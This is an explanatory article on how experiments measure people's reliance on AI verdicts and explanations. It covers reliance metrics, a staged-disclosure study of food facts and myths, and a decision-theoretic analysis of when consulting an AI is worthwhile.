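# Experiments that measure when people rely on an AI's verdict and its explanation

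## What does it mean to rely on an AI, and how is reliance usually measured?

Research on human–AI decision-making studies how people respond to an AI system's answers when making decisions, such as when a doctor reads a scan or a loan officer weighs an application. In these experiments, participants decide a series of cases with output available from an AI that is sometimes wrong, and researchers record their decisions. The researchers usually know the correct answers. Most experiments show the AI's output to every participant. Some use staged disclosure, in which participants decide whether to see the AI's answer, then whether to see the reasons for it, and then whether to accept it.

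Suppose a participant has to mark the statement "Brown eggs are more nutritious than white eggs" as a fact or a myth, a task like the one in Mei and colleagues' 2025 study of food facts and myths. An AI answers "myth". That answer, without any reasons, is the verdict, which papers also call a decision, advice, a recommendation or a prediction. The AI may add that shell colour depends on the hen's breed and that nutrient content depends on its feed. This is the explanation, meaning the reasons or factors the AI gives to support its verdict.

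Reliance is behaviour in which a person's decision depends on the AI's output. A participant who would have marked "fact" but marks "myth" after seeing the verdict has relied on the AI. Another participant, who already knew the answer about eggs, gives the same answer without relying on the AI. Deference is narrower than reliance and means adopting a verdict because the AI gave it, rather than because its reasons were convincing. If the point about hens and feed persuaded the first participant, she relied on the AI without deferring to it.

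Trust is an attitude, and it does not always match reliance. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, give the example of a client who distrusts a bank adviser but still concludes that the advice is the best option available. Someone can also trust an adviser in general but reject one particular recommendation. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) makes a similar distinction, defining trust as a willingness to accept vulnerability and reliance as acting on advice. Questionnaires are therefore a poor substitute for observing behaviour. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), participants' ratings of their own reliance correlated at 0.425 with their tendency to follow the AI, so the ratings accounted for about 18 per cent of the variation in behaviour.

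Appropriate reliance means following the AI when it is right and overriding it when it is wrong. Following a wrong verdict is overreliance, and rejecting a right one is underreliance. This standard is demanding because participants do not know which verdicts are wrong. Schemmer and colleagues distinguish systematic errors, which follow a pattern a person might spot, from random errors, which follow none. If all of an AI's errors were random and it did better than the person on average, the person's best policy would be to follow it every time. A case-by-case count would still classify following the wrong verdicts as overreliance, even though no better policy existed. Such counts therefore suit tasks in which people have some chance of telling right verdicts from wrong ones.

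### Two designs in which everyone sees the verdict

In the one-step design, the participant sees the egg statement and the AI's verdict together and answers once. This is quick, but researchers cannot tell from a single answer what the AI contributed. Casolin, Salim and Newell (2024) make this their main objection to much earlier work in *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance*. They argue that unless researchers measure how people perform both before and after seeing the AI's output, they cannot separate reliance from an outcome that would have occurred anyway. A control group that never sees the AI solves part of the problem by providing an estimate of unaided accuracy, which is how often people would be right on the same cases without the AI's output. But the estimate is for the group, so researchers still don't know what a particular participant would have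 said about the eggs without the AI.

In the two-step design, the participant first decides alone, then sees the AI's verdict, then keeps or revises the decision. The procedure comes from research on human advice, where psychologists call it the judge-advisor system. The "judge" makes the decision and the "advisor" recommends one. According to *Sleep Deprivation and Advice Taking*, Sniezek and Buckley introduced it as a way to study advice-taking systematically, often by computer and with an advisor whom the judge never meets. Researchers could therefore replace the advisor with an AI model without changing the procedure much.

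In one of the three tasks in Tsuchiya and Baba's *More Isn't Always Better* (2026), the participant reads a profile with seven features, including age, occupation and weekly working hours. The participant predicts whether the person described earned more than 50,000 dollars a year and rates their confidence on a seven-point scale. The next screen shows the AI's prediction with a short explanation in ordinary language. The participant then predicts again and rates their confidence again.

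Researchers vary the procedure. The experiment in *Algorithm, Expert, or Both?* (2024) showed advice only when it contradicted the participant's first answer, because none of the ten students in a pre-study changed an answer that the advice confirmed. This saves time, but participants who learn the rule can infer from the absence of advice that it agrees with them.

*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 studies. Twenty used a procedure with two or more steps and four used a one-step procedure, with some using both. The review included only studies with a behavioural measure of appropriate reliance. Most such measures need a first answer from the participant, so procedures with two or more steps probably make up a smaller share of the wider field. Having to commit to a first answer can also change how much people rely on what they see next.

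### How far people move towards the verdict

One invented participant can illustrate all the measures that apply to fact-or-myth tasks. She judges 20 food statements in two steps. Her first answers are right on 13 statements, and the AI's verdicts are also right on 13, though not the same 13. Her first answer matches the verdict on ten statements (both are right on eight and wrong on two), and she keeps those answers. She and the AI disagree on the other ten, and she switches to the verdict on four of them.

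The agreement rate covers every case:

agreement rate = final answers that match the verdict ÷ all final answers

Hers is 14 out of 20, or 70 per cent. The switching rate covers only the disagreements:

switching rate = answers changed to match the verdict ÷ cases in which the first answer differed from the verdict

Hers is 4 out of 10, or 40 per cent. *Knowing About Knowing* (He, Kuiper and Gadiraju, 2023) reports both measures for an experiment in which 249 people answered logic questions with an AI's help. An advantage of agreement is that researchers can measure it with a one-step design. In the example, though, ten of the fourteen matches existed before she saw any verdict, so the agreement rate of 70 per cent greatly overstates the AI's influence.

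When the answer is a number, people can also move part of the way. The weight of advice expresses how far they went:

weight of advice = (final answer − first answer) ÷ (advice − first answer)

Suppose a participant guesses that a boiled egg has 40 calories, the AI says 80, and she revises her guess to 50. She has moved 10 of the 40 calories between her guess and the advice, so the weight of advice is 0.25. A value of 0 means that she ignored the advice, 0.5 that she moved halfway to it, and 1 that she adopted it. According to *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018), the measure is useful because it distinguishes people who moved close to the model's estimate, whose weight is high, from people who started there, whose weight is low. Research on human advice has long used the measure, and *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making* draws on 129 independent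 samples.

Judge-advisor studies typically find that people move, on average, about 0.3 of the way from their own estimate to the advisor's, according to *In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy*, so people tend to favour their own judgement. The same average would arise if everyone moved that far or if three people in ten adopted the advice and seven ignored it. *Right, No Matter Why* (2023), a paper on AI fact-checking of health questions, cites evidence for something closer to the second case, with people either keeping their own estimate or switching to the advisor's if they are confident in the advisor.

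*Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026) notes that the ratio can also fall below 0 or rise above 1, and that it becomes unstable when the advice is close to the first estimate. A participant who starts at 78 calories, hears 80 and ends at 85 has a weight of 3.5, from a revision of only seven calories. If the first estimate equals the advice, the ratio is undefined.

### Whether the movement was right

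None of these rates takes account of whether the person or the AI was right. Researchers can instead measure accuracy by counting correct final answers. This is the most common measure in the review by Raees and Papangelis, used in 16 of 22 studies. The participant with the 20 food statements improves from 13 correct answers to 15, but her accuracy doesn't show how she improved. Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, note that the same gain can follow from adopting right advice more often or from getting better at telling right advice from wrong. Somebody who is right on 60 per cent of cases can reach 75 per cent just by copying an AI that is right on 75 per cent.

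Their own experiment shows why the distinction matters. In it, 240 people judged used-car prices with an AI that combined photographs and technical specifications. Participants followed its advice more when they could see that the photo-based and specification-based assessments agreed, but they were no better at spotting its errors. The AI was right 75 per cent of the time whether or not the two assessments agreed.

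Researchers can describe reliance in more detail by combining the person's first answer, the AI's verdict and the person's final answer. When the first answer and the verdict disagree and one of them is right, four patterns can occur.

| First answer | Verdict | Final answer | Pattern | Cases in the example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | Right | Error corrected with the AI's help | 3 |
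| Wrong | Right | Wrong | Underreliance | 2 |
| Right | Wrong | Right | Own right answer kept | 4 |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | Overreliance | 1 |

Schemmer and colleagues leave out the cases in which the verdict merely confirms the first answer. If all three entries are the same, they argue, nobody can tell objectively whether the participant relied on the AI or on herself. From the remaining cases they form two ratios:

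relative AI reliance = wrong first answers corrected after a right verdict ÷ all wrong first answers followed by a right verdict

relative self-reliance = right first answers kept against a wrong verdict ÷ all right first answers followed by a wrong verdict

In the example, relative AI reliance is 3 out of 5, or 60 per cent, and relative self-reliance is 4 out of 5, or 80 per cent. The two ratios need to be read together, because a participant who copies every verdict scores 100 per cent on relative AI reliance and zero on relative self-reliance, and one who ignores every verdict scores the reverse.

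Schemmer and colleagues tested the ratios on 200 participants, who each classified 16 hotel reviews as genuine or fake. They chose the reviews so that the AI was right on exactly half. Participants who saw only the verdict corrected 29.59 per cent of their wrong first answers when the AI was right, and kept 71.87 per cent of their right ones when it was wrong. A second group also saw highlights on the words that most influenced the verdict, and its figures were 38.87 and 69.45 per cent. The rise in corrections was borderline significant (p = 0.05), and the fall in answers kept was not significant. The groups' final accuracy, 53.94 and 56.30 per cent, did not differ significantly.

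Schemmer and colleagues conclude that the highlights did more than make people rely more on all advice, right or wrong, because that would have significantly lowered relative self-reliance. This is plausible but not secure, because relative self-reliance did fall slightly. Participants' first answers were also right only about 55 per cent of the time, so each ratio is based on roughly four reviews per participant.

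Papers also use different names for the same outcome. Casolin and colleagues set out all eight combinations of right or wrong first answer, verdict and final answer under three naming schemes from the literature. A wrong first answer that becomes right after a right verdict is "appropriate reliance" in one scheme, "correct AI reliance" in another and "beneficial over-reliance" in the third. Overreliance percentages from different papers are comparable only if their denominators match. The participant in the example ended up with the AI's answer on three of its seven wrong verdicts, so her overreliance is 43 per cent. If only the cases in which her first answer was right are counted, it is one in five, or 20 per cent.

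### Equal accuracy, different errors

Fact-or-myth tasks allow two kinds of mistake: calling a fact a myth, and calling a myth a fact. Signal detection theory, a framework for decisions under uncertainty, separates the ability to tell the two apart from the readiness to say "myth". Let H be the hit rate, the share of myths that a person marks as myths, and F the false alarm rate, the share of facts that the person wrongly marks as myths. The function Z turns each share into a position on the standard normal curve, so that 50 per cent becomes 0 and 84 per cent becomes roughly 1. Then:

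sensitivity: d′ = Z(H) − Z(F)

criterion: c = −0.5 × [Z(H) + Z(F)]

Higher sensitivity means better discrimination. The higher the criterion, the more evidence the person needs before saying "myth".

Suppose two people each judge 100 myths and 100 facts. The first marks 84 of the myths and 44 of the facts as myths, while the second marks 56 of the myths and 16 of the facts as myths. Both are right 140 times out of 200, and both have a sensitivity of about 1.15. Their criteria are −0.42 and +0.42, because the first person calls statements myths more readily. Accuracy scores alone would not show that the first person rejects many true statements and the second accepts many false ones.

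Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, found that the way AI help was presented affected participants' criterion but had no significant effect on their accuracy or sensitivity. The 290 participants looked at sets of 16 words and judged whether a given theme was present. Some had no AI, some saw a recommendation, with or without an explanation, from a system that was right 70 per cent of the time, and some could explore evidence for and against the theme without any recommendation. The criterion was 1.16 without AI. A recommendation alone lowered it by 0.19, and a recommendation with an explanation lowered it by 0.34. Exploring the evidence without a recommendation did not change it significantly.

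With shifts of that size, people who saw recommendations were still cautious about declaring a theme present, but less so. Whether the change does harm depends on which kind of mistake is worse. Benk and Miller have forensic work in mind, where a false match can put an innocent person under suspicion.

### What the record leaves out

All these measures start from a verdict that the experimenter put on the screen, so they cannot show whether the participant wanted it. A participant who was stuck and wanted help produces the same data as one who would have preferred to answer without the AI and changed their answer only because the verdict was there.

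The explanation raises a similar difficulty. Tsuchiya and Baba required participants to pick out the features highlighted in the AI's explanation before continuing. This makes people more likely to read the explanation, but the experiment then can't show whether they would have read it unprompted. They may not always do so, since *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* cites earlier work in which agreeing with an AI's conclusion made people scrutinise its reasoning less. Following the advice and using the explanation are also separate behaviours. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* measured them separately and found that self-rated reliance correlated at only 0.26 with use of the explanation, well below its correlation with following the advice. A standard two-step experiment records the same three entries for the brown eggs (fact, myth, myth) whether a participant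 switches after thinking about hens and their feed or without looking at the explanation.

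## What happens in an experiment where people choose at each stage?

Mei, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Passing the Buck to AI* (*ACM Transactions on Computer-Human Interaction*), wanted to know whether people who tend to leave decisions to others also turn to an AI more readily. They registered their hypotheses in advance and ran an experiment with staged disclosure. The 810 volunteers marked statements about food as facts or myths, and could ask for an AI's verdict on each one and then for its explanation.

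### One statement, screen by screen

On the first screen, the participant sees a statement, such as "Pregnant women should be eating for two", and can answer fact, answer myth, or ask to see the AI's decision. A participant who answers at this point goes on to the next statement without seeing the AI's decision.

A participant who asks for the verdict sees that the AI's answer is "fact". She can then answer "fact", answer "myth", press a button labelled "Use the AI decision", or ask for the explanation. If she asks for the explanation, she sees up to three sentences of reasons to think the statement is a fact, then gives her answer and moves on. The AI's verdict is wrong here, because the researchers count the statement as a myth.

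A choice point is a step at which the participant can either ask for more information or decide at once. Her path is the sequence of choices she makes on one statement, from first seeing it to giving her final answer. Leaving aside the acceptance button, she can take three paths: answering alone, after the verdict, or after both the verdict and the explanation. She can't read the explanation without first seeing the verdict, because the order is fixed.

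Unlike in the two-step experiments, participants don't have to give a first answer before the verdict appears. This is closer to everyday use, in which people can consult an AI before they have formed a view. But without a first answer to compare, researchers cannot calculate relative AI reliance or relative self-reliance.

For each statement, Mei and colleagues recorded whether the participant asked for the verdict, whether she opened the explanation, how long she took to answer after opening it, and her final answer. At the end of the session, participants rated how much they had relied on the AI, from 1 (not at all) to 5 (all the time).

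### The statements and the AI's answers

The 30 statements came from *Food Myths or Food Facts?* (Florença, Ferreira and colleagues, 2021), which surveyed 503 people in Portugal online. Nine are facts and 21 are myths. They range from easy statements, such as "Water is essential to the normal function of all organs", to ones that even people working in nutrition-related fields got wrong in the survey.

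Some of the labels are debatable. For example, "The day should always start with breakfast" is labelled a fact, so any participant who answered "myth" because of the word "always" was marked wrong. Debatable labels affect the accuracy figures but not the record of what each participant asked for.

Mei and colleagues collected the AI's answers in July 2023. They asked ChatGPT whether each statement was a fact or a myth, then had it shorten its answer to fewer than four sentences. They used the word "fact" or "myth" as the verdict and the rest of the answer as the explanation. Participants saw these stored texts, so everyone who asked about a given statement saw the same answer, but nobody could ask ChatGPT follow-up questions as they could in ordinary use. The experiment also didn't give participants a way to search the web.

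ChatGPT's verdicts differed from the survey's labels on only three of the 30 statements. To get more wrong verdicts, the researchers reversed six of its correct ones and had ChatGPT write arguments that people might use for the wrong side. This left 21 right verdicts and nine wrong ones. Each participant judged ten statements, six drawn at random from those with right verdicts and four from those with wrong ones.

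The verdicts shown to participants were therefore right 60 per cent of the time, while ChatGPT's original verdicts had matched the labels 90 per cent of the time. The study is evidence about people's choices, but it doesn't measure how accurate current AI systems are, because the verdicts came from a 2023 model and the researchers had altered some of them.

The instructions asked participants to imagine that their manager wanted a nutrition pamphlet to share with an organisation working on children's health, and that they had to decide which of the statements were facts. The instructions also warned that the AI's suggestions might not always be accurate and said participants could choose whether to use them. Mei and colleagues acknowledge that this warning could have discouraged people from asking for the AI's verdict, or encouraged them to examine it more critically. Every participant read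 the warning, so the study cannot show how much difference it made.

### The volunteers

Participants joined through LabintheWild, a website where volunteers take part in online studies. The advertisement read "What is your decision-making style?", and people who finished the study received a profile of their style and their score on the food statements. Between August 2023 and April 2024, 917 people took part. The researchers excluded 107 of them, including 18 who finished in under four minutes and 54 who took more than 20. Others had not completed the study, had taken it before, or had given the same extreme answer to every question about their decision style.

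The remaining 810 participants came from 69 countries, with 44 per cent from the United States. They were between 12 and 90 years old, with an average age of 31. About 40 per cent rated their knowledge of nutrition as above average or expert, and only 16 per cent as below average. People who rate their own knowledge highly have less reason to consult an AI, so a different sample might have consulted it more often.

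Volunteers who want to know their score have a reason to try hard, but they lose nothing if they get a food statement wrong. Mei and colleagues list this as a limitation and call for similar experiments on tasks with higher stakes. At the time of the study, 64 of the 810 volunteers said they didn't know what conversational AI was. People who have since grown used to consulting AI systems might ask at a different rate.

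### How often people asked

On average, participants answered 70 per cent of the statements without the AI. They asked for the verdict on the other 30 per cent and, in roughly three out of four of those cases, also opened the explanation (23 per cent of all statements). Some participants never asked for a verdict and others asked every time.

Over ten statements, each participant saw about three verdicts on average and skipped the explanation for fewer than one of them. That is enough data to describe the paths taken by the whole group, but too little to say much about how any one person uses an AI.

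Hardly anyone pressed "Use the AI decision". Participants who wanted to adopt the verdict nearly always chose "fact" or "myth" themselves. Mei and colleagues suggest that the layout of the options may have been confusing, or that people may have wanted to feel that the final decision was their own. The study has no test that could distinguish between these explanations. If people had used the button, it would have shown when they openly handed the decision to the AI.

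### How long people spent on the explanation

Participants took about 14 seconds on average to answer after opening an explanation. This time includes both reading and deciding, and the researchers could not check whether participants were looking at the text. A long time could mean careful reading, hesitation, or distraction.

The number of recorded reading times is also lower than it should be. The 810 participants judged 8,100 statements, so if they opened the explanation on 23 per cent of them, there should be about 1,860 reading times. The statistical model of reading time has only 1,542 observations, and Mei and colleagues do not explain the difference of roughly 320.

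The gap may come from how the researchers defined reading time. They counted it only when a participant selected an answer after opening the explanation. Someone who had already selected "myth", then opened the explanation to check and kept the same answer, may have had no reading time recorded. If this accounts for the whole gap, participants used about one in six of the opened explanations to check an answer rather than form one. The researchers may also have removed unusually long or short times, which is common in studies of this kind.

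### Agreement and accuracy

Participants' final answers matched the AI's verdict on about 83 per cent of statements when they had asked for it, and on 67 per cent when they had not. The AI cannot have influenced answers given without seeing its verdict, so the 83 per cent, like other agreement rates, overstates how much people relied on it.

Mei and colleagues also report that 395 of the 810 participants, or 49 per cent, agreed with the AI every time they chose to see its verdict. This does not establish that there was a separate group who followed the AI unconditionally, because people who see only a few verdicts can easily agree with all of them. For example, if participants had an 83 per cent chance of agreeing with each verdict, independently of the others, someone who saw three would have a 57 per cent chance of agreeing with all three.

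Accuracy depends heavily on whether the AI was right. The table below shows the percentage of correct answers and the number of answers each percentage is based on. These counts are sums of the subgroup sizes in the paper's appendix.

| | AI's verdict right | AI's verdict wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Participant saw the verdict | 90% correct (1,409 answers) | 23% correct (1,008 answers) |
| Participant did not see it | 84% correct (3,451 answers) | 57% correct (2,232 answers) |

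Participants who saw the verdict did 6 percentage points better than those who didn't when it was right, and 34 points worse when it was wrong. Part of this imbalance arises because a group that is already right 84 per cent of the time can gain at most 16 points. The gaps don't measure the effect of seeing the verdict, because participants chose when to look and may have looked mostly when they were unsure.

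The statements with wrong verdicts were also harder. The participants in the bottom row saw no verdicts, and they were right on 84 per cent of the statements that came with right verdicts for other participants, but on only 57 per cent of those that came with wrong ones. The harder statements include popular beliefs, such as that carbohydrates at night cause weight gain, or that a glass of lemon water on an empty stomach helps people to lose weight. Each statement always came with the same verdict, so the fall from 90 to 23 per cent reflects the difficulty of the statements as well as the AI's errors. Researchers could avoid this by giving each statement a right verdict for half of the participants and a wrong one for the rest.

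Overall, participants were right on 70 per cent of the statements, compared with the 60 per cent they would have scored by adopting every AI verdict. Because most of the statements were myths, answering "myth" every time would also have scored about 70 per cent on average. Participants weren't necessarily guessing, but overall accuracy is a weak measure of what they knew, and their readiness to say "myth" could affect their scores considerably. The paper does not report hit rates and false alarm rates, which would help to separate participants' knowledge from their readiness to say "myth".

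The table's combined columns show that participants were right on about 62 per cent of the statements whose verdict they saw and 73 per cent of the others, so they did worse on average when they consulted the AI. That result depends on the researchers' choice to make four verdicts in ten wrong. If they had used ChatGPT's original answers, only about one in ten would have been wrong, and participants might well have done better when they consulted the AI.

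### Three styles of decision-making

To study who asked for help, Mei and colleagues used the Melbourne Decision-Making Questionnaire, which the psychologist Leon Mann and colleagues published in 1997. It builds on Mann's earlier work with Irving Janis on how people cope with the stress of making decisions. In their theory, everyone is capable of every style but tends to use one more than the others. The styles are ways of coping and can change with the situation, so they are not fixed personality traits. The experiment used three of the questionnaire's scales:

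- Vigilance means gathering and weighing information carefully before deciding. A typical item is "I like to consider all of the alternatives."
- Hypervigilance means deciding in a hurried and anxious way. A typical item is "I feel as if I am under tremendous time pressure when making decisions."
- Buckpassing means avoiding decisions or leaving them to someone else. A typical item is "I prefer to leave decisions to others."

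Participants answered each item "true for me" (2 points), "sometimes true for me" (1 point) or "not true for me" (0 points). The vigilance and buckpassing scales have six items each, and the hypervigilance scale has five. Participants averaged 9.41 out of 12 for vigilance, 4.56 out of 12 for buckpassing and 4.25 out of 10 for hypervigilance. The researchers left out a fourth scale, procrastination, because studying it would have meant giving participants unlimited time.

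The items within each scale were reasonably consistent with one another. Cronbach's alpha, a measure of this consistency that runs from 0 to 1, was 0.81 for buckpassing and 0.74 for each of the other two scales. Buckpassing and hypervigilance overlapped considerably, with a correlation of 0.59. This makes it difficult to tell which of them is related to the outcome when a statistical model includes both.

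To make the questionnaire feel shorter, the researchers put ten of its 17 items before the food task and seven after it. Someone who has just asked an AI about most of the statements may be more inclined to agree that she prefers to leave decisions to others. Some of the link between the scale and the behaviour would then exist because the behaviour influenced the answers.

### Nine hypotheses

Mei and colleagues made three predictions for each scale, about asking for the verdict, time spent on the explanation, and self-reported reliance. They expected vigilant people to ask for the verdict as further information, read the explanation for longer, and then rely mainly on their own judgement. Hypervigilant people would ask quickly, read little and rely on what they found. Buckpassers would do the same, but to avoid making the decision themselves.

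| Higher score on | Asking for the verdict | Time on the explanation | Self-reported reliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vigilance | Predicted more; not supported | Predicted longer; supported | Predicted lower; not supported |
| Hypervigilance | Predicted more; not supported | Predicted shorter; not supported | Predicted higher; not supported |
| Buckpassing | Predicted more; supported, but weaker with demographic controls | Predicted shorter; supported | Predicted higher; supported |

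Four of the nine predictions held, and three of those concerned buckpassing. The 139 participants who scored more than one standard deviation below the average for buckpassing asked for the verdict on 25 per cent of statements, compared with 33 per cent for the 132 who scored more than one standard deviation above it. Over ten statements, that is 2.5 verdicts compared with 3.3. Mei and colleagues call the effect small to medium and argue that it could matter more for people who use AI often. That is possible, but a single session of ten statements cannot show whether the difference persists.

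The relationship between buckpassing and asking for the verdict also weakened when the researchers accounted for demographic characteristics. Its p-value rose to 0.06, just above the usual threshold of 0.05. They think this is because buckpassing is related to those characteristics. Participants under 18 averaged 5.59 on the buckpassing scale, while those aged 45 to 54 averaged 3.03. People with less education also scored higher, as did those who rated their nutrition knowledge lower.

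Whether the weaker estimate is the better one depends on how the controls are related to buckpassing. If younger people ask more often for reasons unrelated to buckpassing, such as greater familiarity with ChatGPT, then the controls remove a misleading association and the weaker estimate is better. Self-rated knowledge is harder to interpret. A person who knows little about nutrition has a good reason to ask, whatever her decision style. But a habit of leaving decisions to others might lead people to rate their knowledge as low, in which case controlling for the rating would remove part of the effect the researchers were looking for.

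Buckpassing did not significantly predict whether participants opened the explanation (p = 0.12). People with high buckpassing scores spent less time on the explanations they opened, while people with high vigilance scores spent more. Both results cover only statements for which a participant chose to see the verdict and then the explanation, and both could be affected by the missing reading times.

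Buckpassing was more clearly linked to self-reported reliance. Each additional point on the buckpassing scale was associated with 9 per cent higher odds of choosing a higher reliance rating, after adjusting for demographic characteristics, nutrition knowledge and opinion of AI. Among participants with low buckpassing scores, 12 per cent rated their reliance at 4 or 5, compared with 20 per cent of those with high scores.

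Other characteristics mattered at least as much. Participants who rated their nutrition knowledge as average had 86 per cent higher odds of reporting more reliance than those who rated it as above average, roughly the same difference as seven points of buckpassing. Those who thought that AI was usually or always correct had 41 per cent higher odds than the rest. Even with all these characteristics, the statistical model explained little of the variation in people's ratings.

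Mei and colleagues suggest that vigilance and hypervigilance may not have predicted who asked for the verdict because participants' scores varied less on those scales than on buckpassing. This is plausible for vigilance, where most people scored near the top, but less convincing for hypervigilance. Relative to the length of each scale, hypervigilance scores were about as spread out as buckpassing scores, with a standard deviation of 2.61 on a scale of 10 compared with 3.03 on a scale of 12.

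The accuracy figures do not establish the claim in the paper's introduction that buckpassers are more susceptible to misinformation from an AI. On statements where the AI was wrong, participants with high buckpassing scores were right 45 per cent of the time and those with low scores 49 per cent, a difference that was not significant. The appendix describes these participants as "exposed" to wrong verdicts, but those who did see a wrong verdict were right only 23 per cent of the time, so the percentages must also include people who never asked for one. Mei and colleagues say they cannot draw firm conclusions about how buckpassing affects the quality of people's decisions, and that further work must establish whether buckpassers rely too much on the AI or only consult it more often. They have published the demographic details, style scores and AI interactions of all 810 participants so that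 others can repeat and extend the analysis.

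## Why show the verdict first and the explanation only on request?

In the food study, participants had to ask for the verdict and the explanation separately. Many experiments show both at once, which is simpler, but then researchers can't tell which of the two changed a participant's answer.

Researchers can estimate the average effect of adding an explanation by showing one group only the verdict and another group both, as Schemmer and colleagues did with hotel reviews. But this comparison doesn't show who read the explanation or who wanted it. When the verdict comes first and the explanation appears only on request, researchers have a record of each request and know that the explanation cannot have influenced anyone who answered before opening it.

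The verdict comes first because explanations tend to reveal it. Anyone who reads the explanation about brown eggs can work out that the AI's answer is "myth", but the word "myth" alone reveals nothing about the reasons. If the explanation came first, few participants would still need to ask for the verdict, so the record of who asked would mean little.

Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, separated the effect of the verdict from that of the explanation by showing every participant first one and then the other. Their 27 participants solved up to 16 visual puzzles, each with a missing panel to identify. They answered alone, could revise their answer after seeing the AI's, and could revise it again after seeing either a written explanation or a heatmap of the image. Accuracy rose from 37.0 to 49.8 per cent after the verdict and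 was 48.8 per cent after the explanation. Average confidence, on a five-point scale, hardly changed after the verdict (3.66 to 3.61) but rose to 3.81 after the explanation. If participants had seen the verdict and explanation together, the researchers could not have told that accuracy rose after the verdict and confidence after the explanation.

The rise in confidence may have come from seeing the puzzle a third time rather than from the explanation, because no group had a third look without an explanation. The accuracy result may not apply to other tasks. In another experiment by Cohen and colleagues, 80 people answered written logic questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test. Those who saw the verdict with an AI-written explanation got 72.5 per cent right, compared with 48.5 per cent for those who saw only the verdict. Each group had only 20 people, but the difference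 is large. Participants couldn't decline to see the explanation in either experiment, so the results can't show who would have asked for it.

### When is it worth asking?

Decision theory offers a benchmark for when a rational person would ask. *Unexploited Information Value in Human-AI Collaboration* (2024) measures the value of additional information by comparing the ideal use of it with the ideal use of what the person already has:

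value of information = expected payoff of the best decision with it − expected payoff of the best decision without it

Information that could not change the decision has no value in this sense, however accurate it is. A rational person asks for information only if its value outweighs the effort of asking.

Suppose a right answer earns 100 points and a wrong one earns none. Looking at the verdict takes time worth 2 points, and reading the explanation takes time worth another 4. The participant knows that the AI is right 80 per cent of the time, whether the statement is a fact or a myth. She is 60 per cent confident that the statement about brown eggs is a fact, so answering "fact" without looking at the verdict would earn her 60 points on average.

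If she asks for the verdict, there is a 56 per cent chance that the AI will agree with her (0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.2), which would raise her confidence in "fact" to 86 per cent. There is a 44 per cent chance that it will answer "myth". Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, then gives the probability that the statement is a myth:

(0.4 × 0.8) ÷ (0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.2) = 0.32 ÷ 0.44 = 73 per cent

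She should therefore switch. Her best policy is to always adopt the verdict, so she will be right 80 per cent of the time. The verdict is worth 20 points to her and asking for it deducts 2, so she should ask.

Now suppose she is 95 per cent confident. If the AI answers "myth", her confidence in "fact" falls only to 83 per cent, and she should keep her answer. The verdict alone can't change her decision, so it isn't worth even 2 points.

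The explanation's value depends on how well it helps her tell right verdicts from wrong ones. Suppose she finds the explanation convincing 90 per cent of the time when the verdict is right and 50 per cent of the time when it is wrong. If she was 60 per cent confident in "fact" and the AI said "myth", a convincing explanation raises the probability of "myth" from 73 to 83 per cent. An unconvincing one lowers it to 35 per cent, and she should go back to "fact". Reading the explanation therefore raises her chance of being right from 73 to 79 per cent, a gain of about 6 points, which is more than the 4 she loses by reading it. If the AI agreed with her, "fact" remains more likely than "myth" even after an unconvincing explanation, so she has no reason to read it.

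The same calculation gives different advice at other levels of confidence:

| Confidence in her own answer | Ask for the verdict? | Ask for the explanation? |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | Yes | No, adopt the verdict |
| 60% | Yes | Only if the verdict contradicts her |
| 82% | Yes, by a small margin | Only if the verdict contradicts her |
| 95% | No | No |

When she is 82 per cent confident in her own answer, she trusts it more than the AI's, so the verdict alone would never make her switch. The verdict is still worth asking for, because if it contradicts her answer, she knows that the explanation is worth reading. Asking for the verdict therefore doesn't show that a person is prepared to adopt it. When she is 50 per cent confident, the rational choice is to adopt the verdict without reading the explanation, because the explanation would improve her chances of being right by only 2 points.

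The example also shows why people might prefer explanations on request. At 60 per cent confidence, the participant earns about 79 points on average, after costs, if she reads the explanation only when the AI contradicts her, compared with about 77 if she reads it every time.

These results depend on the stakes and on what the participant believes about the AI. If a right answer were worth 10 points instead of 100, the verdict would be worth 2 points to someone who was 60 per cent confident, the same number she would give up to see it. The verdict alone would be worth nothing to her if she thought the AI was right only 60 per cent of the time, the true figure in the food study. A participant who doesn't ask may be sure of her answer, doubt the AI, or not care enough about being right, and the experimenter can't tell which from that alone.

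The example also assumes that the AI's errors are unrelated to the participant's. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) argues that the value of AI help usually depends on what the AI and the person know jointly, not on how well the AI does alone. An accurate AI adds little if it is right only where the person is already right. The paper also notes that people may gain less than the theoretical value because they misinterpret the AI's output or give it too much or too little weight.

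Seeing the verdict first can also make people less likely to look for more information. In *Does AI Help or Harm?*, Chen, Lin and Huang (2026) analyse people who receive free AI advice and then choose how much more information to gather. They prove that when the world has only two possible states, such as fact and myth, the advice never makes a rational person's final decisions worse on average. With three states, the advice can make them worse. In their example, a patient may be at low risk, be severely ill, or have a condition that makes treatment harmful. Without advice, the doctor would run tests. The advice can make her confident enough to skip them, even though they would have improved her decision. The proof applies only loosely to a button in an experiment, because in the model the effort of gathering information depends on how much it reduces uncertainty, whereas a click takes the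 same effort whatever it reveals.

### What other orders can measure

| Order | What researchers can measure | What they lose |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict and explanation together | Accuracy and agreement when people see everything | Prior belief, demand, and which of the two changed the answer |
| Own answer first, then the verdict | Prior belief and changes of mind | How people respond when they have not committed to an answer |
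| Explanation without a verdict | Whether people can reach an answer from the reasons | Any measure of deference, since there is no verdict to adopt |
| Verdict after a delay | The effect of extra time, if another group has no delay | Prior belief, which participants form but never state |
| Verdict, then explanation, each on request | Demand for each, and the point at which people stop | Prior belief, and a fair comparison between people who saw more and people who saw less |

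A delay gives people time to form a view without making them commit to it by stating a first answer. But researchers can't tell whether a participant spent the time thinking about the problem or waiting for the AI.

### Does answering first change how people use the verdict?

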